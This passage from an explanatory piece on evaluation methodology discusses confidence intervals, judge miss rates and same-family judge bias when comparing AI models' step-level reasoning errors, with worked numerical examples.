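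The same problem affects labels based on repeated continuations. If a researcher calls a step correct when at least half of its eight continuations succeed, one lucky continuation can change the label of a step near that threshold. Reporting the fraction of successes with its margin of error, instead of a label, avoids this.

### What benchmarks report

Hebbar and colleagues give a 95% interval for every main result. They calculated the intervals from 10,000 random samples of positions, drawn with replacement, keeping all the claims about each position together. Without chess tools, GPT-5.4 had an F1 of 12.5 at recognising bad moves (interval 2.7 to 22.8), and Claude Opus 4.7 had 22.2 (10.1 to 34.3). These intervals overlap so much that the order of the models means little. With tools, GPT-5.4 reached 97.6, with a lower bound of 93.6. Only 41 of the positions contained bad moves, so the researchers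 stress the effect of tools rather than the ranking of models.

The intervals account for uncertainty from the choice of positions but not from the judge's mistakes. Without tools, 22.0% of GPT-5.4's individual factual claims failed the check, with an interval from 19.9% to 24.1%. But the judge missed 21% of a small set of claims that all four players had confidently rejected. If it missed errors at that rate everywhere and never raised a false alarm, the true figure would be about 28%, well outside the interval. The judge does raise some false alarms, and correcting for them would lower that estimate.

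Fan and colleagues give no confidence intervals with their main results. At locating the first error, their best judge scored 65.8% and the runner-up 62.4%. If the two had graded separate sets of 1,000 independent attempts, this gap would be 1.6 standard errors, too small to establish which judge is better. Both judges graded the same attempts, which probably makes the comparison more precise, but the attempts came from only 200 tasks, which makes it less precise. Readers would need the results for each task to calculate how precise the comparison is.

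### Comparing two models

In a trustworthy comparison of two models' step quality, researchers would state how many problems, chains and steps they used, how they divided the chains into steps, and what they counted as wrong after an earlier error. They would compare the models problem by problem and calculate the margin of error by resampling whole problems. They would also report the results with and without borderline steps, and how many other models or benchmarks they had tried. Regan asks how many people were playing for the same reason, since an extreme result is more likely to occur by chance when there are more attempts.

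Suppose a judge finds errors in 4.0% of model A's steps and 5.0% of model B's, on the same 200 problems. If the difference varies from problem to problem with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, model A's measured error rate is lower by 1.0 ± 0.85 points. Even though this interval excludes zero, the lead could still come from the judge's bias. If the judge comes from the same family as model A and misses 40% of model A's errors but only 20% of model B's, the true error rates are 6.7% and 6.3%, and model B is slightly better.

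The comparison therefore also needs the judge's miss rate for each model, which requires steps that people have checked independently. Measuring a miss rate of 20% to within 4 percentage points takes about 400 known errors. If 6% of steps are wrong, people would have to read about 6,700 steps from each model to find that many, and more if the errors are concentrated in a few chains.
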